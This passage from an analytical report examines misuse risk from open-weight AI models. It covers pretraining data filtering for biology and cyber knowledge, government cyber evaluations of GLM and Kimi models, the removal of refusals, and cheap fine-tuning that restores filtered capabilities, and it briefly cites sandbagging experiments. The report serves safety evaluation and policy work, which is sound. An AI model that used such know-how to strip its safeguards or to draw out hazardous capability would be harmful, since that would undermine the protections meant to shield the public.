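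The larger trial is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss because its participants had access to o3 and several other strong models, and OpenAI had found the modified gpt-oss weaker than o3 on most of its biology tests. But Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Their participants were still learning how to use AI, and 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image for help. The participants also used the companies' own models, not an open-weight model fine-tuned for the work. No such trial has directly tested whether fine-tuning on easy examples would make a model more useful to a novice.

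The poor completion rate may be due to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing laboratory work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which similarly found that trained scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

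In November 2026, however, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* reported that bad advice had caused part of the failure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. One task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 29 had used a plan that could work. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 with a workable plan, so a lack of practical skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

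The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, and it suggests that new trials could find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard. Both pieces come from SecureBio, and neither replaces a new trial, but the notebook evidence is specific enough to take seriously.

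Better benchmarks could also narrow the gap by correcting overestimates of what models can do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. It argues that tests built from the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Such tests would make a model that does well on tidy questions but badly on messy ones look more dangerous than it is, and some of the 2025 tests probably had this problem.

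The best available estimates of how much a given improvement in novices' performance would matter are guesses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold effect. Their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the original trial's result and one another's forecasts.

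All the scores and trial results from 2025 describe models that developers have long since surpassed. The zeros on the simulated networks, the shortfall on ProtocolQA and the 5.2% completion rate come from systems of that summer, so they don't show the limits of what an open-weight model can do at the end of 2026. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was still running, as one of its authors recalls in a post published by METR (2026).

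The same post proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the results of the quicker benchmarks. If a trial finds a closed model more dangerous than expected, its developer can then tighten the safeguards. The author notes that this doesn't work for releases a developer can't reverse, including any model whose weights are already public.

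## Models trained without hazardous knowledge

OpenAI couldn't tell whether gpt-oss failed the hardest security challenges because it lacked the skill or because earlier training had already brought out whatever skill it had. The same doubt applies to any ordinary model, since nobody knows exactly what it learned in pretraining. Researchers can avoid the problem by training two copies of a model from scratch and leaving one subject out of one copy's training data.

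Such pairs test the premise that the model already has the expert knowledge. Easy examples contain almost none of the facts needed to answer hard questions, so a model that never learned those facts should still get hard questions wrong after training on easy ones. Similarly, Llama 2 still translated badly into Icelandic after a little training.

Comparing a model with a copy trained on filtered data would test whether easy examples work by drawing out knowledge the model already has. If they do, they should improve the unfiltered model's answers to hard questions and do little for the filtered copy's. Equal improvement in both would mean that the examples were teaching the models something or improving their exam technique. Filtering would also be a direct defence, because a developer who keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model doesn't have to foresee every way of drawing it out.

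### A language model with a gap in its biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one model on the unfiltered text, and for the others they filtered out documents on areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

Both filters first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The strict filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The milder filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. In the researchers' checks, the list caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. They had chosen to remove too much rather than too little.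 Even the version of the filter that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a public test of fairly harmless biology knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability to.

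| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Stand-in knowledge, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, filtering the training data lowered the score to about the level of guessing. On multiple-choice questions, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. The remaining lead could come from exam technique or from knowledge the filter missed. Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability.

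Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full version of the test, and open-weight models of its size were already better in 2025. So the experiment shows that a filter can keep a modest amount of specialised knowledge out of a model that isn't very capable.

The researchers then trained the models further on text about the filtered topics. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models withstood when the researchers tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

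### Training that supplied no missing facts

Some other tests in *Deep Ignorance* are more relevant to the question of easy examples, because their training data contained little or none of the material the filter had removed.

In one test, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that might teach research biology. If the filtered model had contained the knowledge and only lacked practice with the format, this training should have helped it catch up. Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap stayed at nearly 10. They conclude that the filtered model most likely lacked knowledge of the subject. Format mattered less here than in the 2024 experiment, probably because O'Brien's models had already been trained on millions of documents of questions and instructions.

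In another experiment, the researchers put 16 solved questions from the stand-in test into the prompt, and the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. These examples were as hard as the test itself, so easier ones would probably not have closed the gap either. This is an inference, because the researchers did not sort the examples by difficulty.

The researchers also trained the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to the biology. The filtered models' scores on the stand-in test did not change, but models that had learned the biology and then had it suppressed quickly began to answer correctly again. The unrelated articles can't have taught them the biology, so the knowledge must have remained in them after the suppression.

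A higher test score may not mean that a model has gained knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false biology, hoping to strengthen the filter, but scores on the stand-in test often went up. False statements shouldn't teach a model true ones, and the researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit clues in the wording of the questions.

### What a filter cannot keep out

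Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using hazardous information that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, with the help of another AI model. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. This matters for open-weight models because anyone can connect one to a search engine.

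O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. That is fair for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for work that involves choosing between many sources, understanding them and applying them to a particular problem. A capable model could help a lot with that work even if it wasn't trained on the subject. Adding a post-training safeguard made the filtered models much worse at using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences stopped every attack in the study.

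O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at keeping out propensities. Earlier researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge. A precise scientific fact, however, appears in only a small share of documents, and a model that misses those documents can't easily work it out. By the same reasoning, filtering should be a poor defence against misuse in cybersecurity, where much of the skill is ordinary programming and persistence.

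More thorough filters remove more hazardous knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter at Anthropic cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random baseline, so a good deal of the capability remained. OpenAI used an even cruder method for gpt-oss, halving some biology collections.

### Filtering word by word

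Knowledge can get past a filter in fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either let such fragments through or discard a lot of harmless text with them.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read those tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

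The researchers measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, removing whole documents was equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computing power, and replacing the medical words was equivalent to less than a seven-thousandth. That model scored close to chance on two medical exams and about as well as an unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine.

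Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This may be surprising, since a more capable model should be better at filling in gaps from what it does know. However, the largest model tested was tiny by 2026 standards, and the trend could change in models that can reason at length.

Rathi and Radford also measured how quickly their models could relearn medicine. They compared filtering with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. At the largest size, the model trained with medical words replaced needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model to catch up with an ordinary one, while the model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much.

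That last figure is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also removed whole documents. The strictness of the filters may explain part of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues accepted many false alarms to miss almost nothing hazardous, while Rathi and Radford set their document filter to balance false alarms against misses. The studies also used different subjects and compared filtering with different methods of suppression.

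### Biological models

Biological foundation models also raise concerns about misuse. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language, and researchers use them to predict how those molecules behave or to design new ones. Developers of several such models have left hazardous sequences out of the training data. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited this filtering as a reason they could safely publish the weights.

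Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested one such filtered model and found that filtering was a weaker safeguard than the model's poor initial scores had suggested. Before retraining, the model's internal activity contained information relevant to the excluded material. Further training quickly restored some of the missing ability, but in other cases the model improved little even after much more training.

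A model can gain information about excluded material even when the filter makes no mistakes. Biological sequences share patterns because living things share ancestry and chemistry, so a model may infer something about an excluded group from the groups it has seen. The measurement may also have added a little information, because reading information out of a model's internal activity involves some training. The researchers had no unfiltered copy of the same model, so they had to compare it with a different one, which makes it hard to say how much the filter removed.

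The AI Security Institute and its collaborators addressed that problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with and without a class of proteins relevant to misuse, then compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

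The filter weakened predictions about the excluded class of proteins but had little effect on others. On one of the main tests, going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about the excluded class only 36% as much with filtering as without it (plausible range 13 to 60%), compared with 99% for all other proteins. As in the medical experiment, larger models lost more from filtering.

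However, further training on the relevant data raised the filtered models' performance on the excluded class to about the level of the unfiltered models. This took little compute and made predictions elsewhere slightly worse. Larger models needed more compute, and Maiwald and colleagues think the amount could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. The institute's summary of the study describes filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

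The researchers trained each model only once and used a single family of models, so exactly how the results change with model size is uncertain. They tested only one way of undoing the filter, and others may take fewer resources. They measured how well the models predict facts about proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

### Why the two kinds of model may differ

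The protein study suggests that filtering is not durable, contrary to the impression *Deep Ignorance* left on many readers. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as durable. O'Brien and colleagues presented 10,000 steps as an amount of training their models could resist, though they wrote that this is not very much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same number as roughly what it takes to undo the filter, and put the computing cost at under $100 for someone who has suitable data and knows how to use it.

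Specialised biological models are usually smaller than leading language models, which makes them cheaper to modify. Their training data come in a standard form, and Maiwald and colleagues say that most data relevant to protein models are public. For this reason, they left the cost of finding and preparing data out of their estimate, but they warn that doing so may not be reasonable for other kinds of model. For a language model, useful expert knowledge may be scattered, unwritten or hard for an outsider to recognise.

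Developers of biological models have fewer safeguards besides data filtering. A model that completes sequences doesn't hold a conversation, so it can't decline a request as a chatbot can. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue that safety methods designed for general models transfer poorly to biological ones and that data filtering alone is not enough. They cite a survey of leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

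A specialised model returns sequences and scores, which mean little to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask for or what to do with the answer. A low-resource adversary would probably get more from a general language model that explains things, though an expert might get more from the specialised model.

The studies also seem to disagree about model size, but their results may not conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Rathi and Radford originally trained their larger models on more text, whereas the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, so the shares have different denominators.

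### Latent knowledge and knowledge taught again

When a filtered model's score recovers, the further training may have drawn out knowledge that was still in the model or taught it the subject, and the final scores can look the same either way. The speed of recovery is one clue. When Rathi and Radford retrained their unlearned model on medical text, its errors fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved more gradually, as one would expect if they had to learn the subject. The effect of unrelated training is another clue. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on encyclopedia articles revived knowledge that had been suppressed, but not knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data.

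A more direct test would use facts that can't be deduced from one another. Suppose a subject consists of 100 such facts. Evaluators train a model on 50 of them and test it on the other 50. If the model gets many more of the untrained facts right than before, the knowledge was probably already in the model, because the training didn't include those facts. If it improves only on the 50 facts it was trained on, the training taught it those facts. The evaluators would also need to rule out the possibility that the model had only become better at answering test questions, for example by giving the same training to a model known to lack knowledge of the subject.

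By these standards, most of the recovery in the language models looks like teaching. The protein results suggest the same, since Maiwald and colleagues conclude that their models needed data from the excluded class to perform well on it and did not readily generalise from other proteins. The information that Wei and colleagues found before retraining is the best evidence of latent knowledge.

Both readings can be partly true. A model gets the specific knowledge from the new data, but if it already understands proteins, or biology in general, it has less to learn about the missing topic than a model starting from nothing. This may be why teaching the topic again takes so little training compared with the original run.

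An adversary's task is much harder if a model has to be taught hazardous knowledge again than if the knowledge is latent. A few easy examples that contain nothing hazardous may be enough to elicit latent knowledge. But those examples don't contain the facts a model is missing, so the adversary has to obtain the expert material itself to teach those facts.

O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining such material may be the main barrier. The makers of the stand-in test and its accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000, and material that is actually dangerous could be harder to assemble. That sum also covered the test questions, so the documents alone cost less. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the harm it could do. Still, if they are even roughly right about the main barrier, the computing cost of under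 $100 is a small part of the total cost.

When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, Stephen Casper, one of its leaders, said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is a reasonable description of a model with little left to draw out, but it is too strong as a claim about what someone with the right data could teach it.

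Having to teach a language model again is also somewhat reassuring, because a person who has the expert documents can already read them, and the model adds only help in understanding and applying them. This is less reassuring for a biological model, which adds much more to its data than a chatbot adds to a textbook, because nobody can read a large collection of sequences and work out what a trained model can predict from it.

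Once someone, such as the biology start-up in METR's example, retrains a filtered model on expert data and publishes the new weights, a low-resource adversary needs neither that data nor the skill to use it. Easy examples might then work on the retrained model even though they would have failed on the original.

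## Open-weight releases of 2026 and how they were tested

In 2026 two Chinese companies further trained open-weight models they had already released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and a further-trained version, GLM-5.3, in August. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July and the weights of its further-trained version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. Government evaluators had already tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 for skill at cyberattacks, so the later models give a rough check on how much a test of a published model can miss.

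### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It could have fine-tuned this copy, but it tested the model only with the developer's refusal training intact. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because people can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

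One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches on the way from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, and the best closed model in the comparison scored 57.2%.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, so the evaluators presumably used a version that Moonshot hosted and could not have fine-tuned it. They mention no further-trained version. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

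Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on none of the 41 flaws. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

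### Partner testing of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names two universities and six security companies or laboratories that worked with Z.ai on the model, and reports that they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. This is good evidence that the model is useful for finding flaws, but it doesn't show what the model could do after further training.

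The weights for GLM-5.3 appeared on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives benchmark scores and describes the test settings in detail. It reports no findings from the two weeks of safety testing and no hazard test of a fine-tuned copy.

Z.ai knew that people would modify the model and, Axios reports, acknowledged at launch that it would have no control over this. The licence permits fine-tuning, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so a small company or a lone adversary would not need one. In November, Z.ai staff joined Tse and colleagues in recommending that developers of open-weight models set more cautious triggers in pre-release tests.

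Most of the outside testing came after the release. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, 20 days later. On 29 September, Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, published an analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as Irregular's strongest result from an openly available model.

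### What further training added to GLM-5.2

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvements to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Comparing the two models therefore shows how much more a well-equipped team could get from a base model that was already public.

| Test, with scores from Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
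|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding software flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0: long computing tasks | 4.6% | 28.3% |

These are Z.ai's own figures, but the large rise on ExploitBench is probably real. The company's score for GLM-5.2 is only 3 points above CAISI's and almost identical to the joint assessment's, so differences in test settings are unlikely to explain a 30-point gain. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

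CAISI's July result measured GLM-5.2 as people could download it that day. CAISI did not claim that the result showed the most the model could ever do, and anyone who used it that way would have been badly wrong within six weeks.

It is unclear whether GLM-5.3's cybersecurity gains are an example of easy-to-hard generalization. Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but the largest gains came in exploiting them, a harder task. The company says this ability developed faster than it expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the training also rewarded the model for exploiting flaws. Z.ai had not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from practice on the easier task.

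The training was also far beyond the means of a low-resource adversary. Z.ai needed more simulated work environments than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build some. The result is evidence about what a well-funded group can add to a published model, but it does not show that training on a few easy questions would have added anything similar. However, anyone can now download GLM-5.3 itself.

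The size of GLM-5.3 still puts some people off. It has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick calls its hardware requirement, a minimum of 217 GB, brutal. Other people are already making the model easier to use, and its download page lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

### The training data Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to limit the cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI research, summarises the announcement's cybersecurity section in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

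Moonshot had found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws with more post-training. The company traced this to security material in the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed security-related data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

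It then compared the released model with a build trained on the unfiltered data. In the in-house test, a model must produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each. The unfiltered build solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%.

Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it shows that the filtering had some effect. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. The effect on a single attempt may have been larger than these three-attempt figures suggest. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81.0% over three attempts would correspond to about 54% and 43% on one attempt. This is only an illustration, because real tasks vary in difficulty and a model often repeats its mistakes.

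Even so, the released model solved four out of five tasks. Most of its ability must have come from something Moonshot left in, such as general programming skill. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that data filtering works better on rare facts than on broad abilities.

The comparison also gives little evidence about the effects of later fine-tuning. Maier doesn't report training the released model on security tasks to see how quickly it regained the missing 9.5 points. The unfiltered build is the same kind of model with the removed data included, so it gives some idea of what restoring that data could achieve. A group that cared only about attacks could surpass that build by concentrating on them, since Moonshot was training a general-purpose model.

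Moonshot defended the release by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with models that were already available. It does not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of cyber ability, and it says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable but incomplete. An equally able open-weight model can still add risk, because its developer can't monitor its users. The argument also considers Kimi K3.1 Pro only as released, when the relevant comparison for misuse may be between the closed models and the best version somebody could make from it.

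*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the failure of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to run attack code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. Three months later, Moonshot reported that a further-trained version of Kimi K3 could run attack code on 81% of the tasks in a different test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tests use different software and Moonshot's includes a short hint. Still, Maier describes the new model as substantially stronger than Kimi K3 at this kind of work, so Kimi K3's score of zero was a poor guide to how much further training could improve it.

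### How hard the evaluators tried

The 2026 documents usually state the time or text limits set for a model, but they give much less detail about attempts to find better prompts, tools or training.

| Evaluator | Model | What the model was allowed | Reported elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 300 messages per ExploitBench task | Developer's recommended settings |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Ten network runs of up to 100 million tokens | No model-specific work described |
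| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | One attempt per ExploitGym task, for two or six hours | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three attempts per in-house task | Maximum reasoning effort on the launch benchmarks |

UK AISI was the most open about this limitation. It made no specific effort at elicitation for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and thinks its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do. The paper covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs on longer ones, and found that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. It planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public.

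The word "slightly" may be optimistic. In Z.ai's tests, the same Kimi K3 model completed 36 of the 869 ExploitGym tasks with two hours for each and 70 with six. CAISI found a smaller effect from a prompt that Z.ai recommended for maths questions. The prompt mainly told GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer, but scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

UK AISI also could not tell why models got stuck partway through an attack. They may have lacked the security skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. If a model knows enough about security but loses track of long tasks, training it on long, harmless programming tasks might make it better at attacks. GLM-5.3's large gain on Terminal Bench and Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score after Moonshot had removed the security data together make this plausible. An evaluator who fine-tuned only on security puzzles, as OpenAI did for part of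 its work on gpt-oss, might miss that improvement.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

OpenAI gives outside evaluators more access to some of its closed models than any of these assessments of open-weight models required. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

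SecureBio tested several versions of the model. Some had all the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Another lacked the biological classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. An unreleased version lacked both the classifiers and the training to refuse hazardous biology requests. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

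During early access, SecureBio found that the first version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same setup. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on that task.

The tested versions all came from the same checkpoint, or saved state of the model, and differed only in their safeguards. This is a stronger test than evaluating the model only as released, because it separates what the model can do from what it is willing to do. It is still not a worst-case evaluation like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. SecureBio describes no version with extra training to make it better at biology.

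A simple formula shows why this matters. On a set of hazardous questions, a model's score is

score = a × c

where a is the share of questions the model answers instead of refusing, and c is the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions and gets 60% of its answers right. Its score is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. If someone removes the refusals, a rises to 100% and the score rises to 60%, assuming that the refused questions were no harder than the others. The model knows no more than it did before. If training on examples from the field then raises c to 75%, the score rises to 75%, and a test that only removed refusals would have missed that last gain.

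SecureBio leaves the questions a model refused out of its knowledge-test scores, so those scores are direct measures of c. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, the four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The safeguards hardly changed c, as expected from the formula.

The cyber results for GLM-5.2 show the opposite case. CAISI found that the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks used to check its safeguards, so *a* was already 100% on those tasks and removing refusals would have added nothing. The later rise from 24.4% to 54.4% therefore came almost entirely from *c*. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests.

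The two changes can overlap. Training a model to stop refusing may damage its other abilities, as it did in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments, or may incidentally improve its answers. A good test would therefore measure accuracy before and after removing refusals, and again after training in the field itself. It could include a few easy examples as well as expert ones, to show whether the easy ones were enough.

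In biology, a different part of the evidence is missing. UK AISI's work on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber ability. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them than the US models did. But CAISI was testing safeguards, so it scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The test therefore measured a but not c. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to the best closed models, so a general lack of scientific knowledge is unlikely to hold it back.

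## Proposals for testing what an adversary could make of a model

Z.ai reported no hazard test of a modified GLM-5.3 when it published the weights in August 2026. In November, a framework its staff wrote with Concordia AI called such tests necessary before the release of a frontier open-weight model. Official guidance in the European Union and the United States also tells evaluators to fine-tune the models they test.

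Few developers of open-weight models follow advice of this kind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

### How an unmeasured gain can change a decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer will not release any model that scores 70 or more on a hazard test, and its new model scores 62 as released. If people later raise the score by 5 points, to 67, the decision to release the model still looks right, but if they raise it by 12, to 74, the developer has published something it meant to hold back. The developer can't tell from the score of 62 which will happen.

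The developer needs to know whether the gain could reach 8 points, and can't tell this from the Supervision Gap Recovered, because the ratio can be high even when the gain is small.

The developer could allow for the unknown gain by lowering its threshold, say to 60. It would then hold the model back in both cases, which is right if the gain is 12 and needlessly cautious if it is 5. Or it could fine-tune the model and measure the gain. This takes more work, but it shows which case applies, as long as the measured gain is close to what other people could achieve.

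### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues recommend measuring the gain and lowering the threshold. They begin their argument by sorting the people who can get hold of an open-weight model into four tiers.

| Tier | What people in it can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and published ways around its safeguards, leaving the weights alone |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools |
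| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build larger systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, money and computing power, and use data of their own |

The developer of a closed model can decide which of these people get access to it, but publishing a model's weights gives access to all of them. Tse and colleagues would therefore judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, and a closed model by how it behaves with its developer's refusals and monitoring in place.

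A low-resource adversary belongs in the first tier or at the lower end of the second. An ordinary user can put ten solved questions in a prompt, which is the method that produced the main results of the 2024 experiment. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples takes a skilled developer, who can do it with few resources only if the model is small enough for one machine.

The framework also sets lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. Safeguards and access rules reduce the risk from a closed model, so a score that is acceptable for it may be too high for a model that anyone can modify and nobody can monitor. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the threshold should be. They weigh capability together with where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm, which depends on measures such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. They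 want one overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark for each factor.

This approach allows for changing circumstances, so a model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable once defences have improved. However, two developers could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

A developer could also count the same gain twice. The framework applies its lower threshold to the model's score as released. In the invented case, a developer that had fine-tuned the model and measured 67 should not reject it for exceeding the lowered threshold of 60, because that threshold already allows for fine-tuning. But restoring the threshold to 70 would ignore the loss of monitoring and the wider range of users, which a fine-tuning test doesn't measure. The framework has no rule for how much of the reduction to keep.

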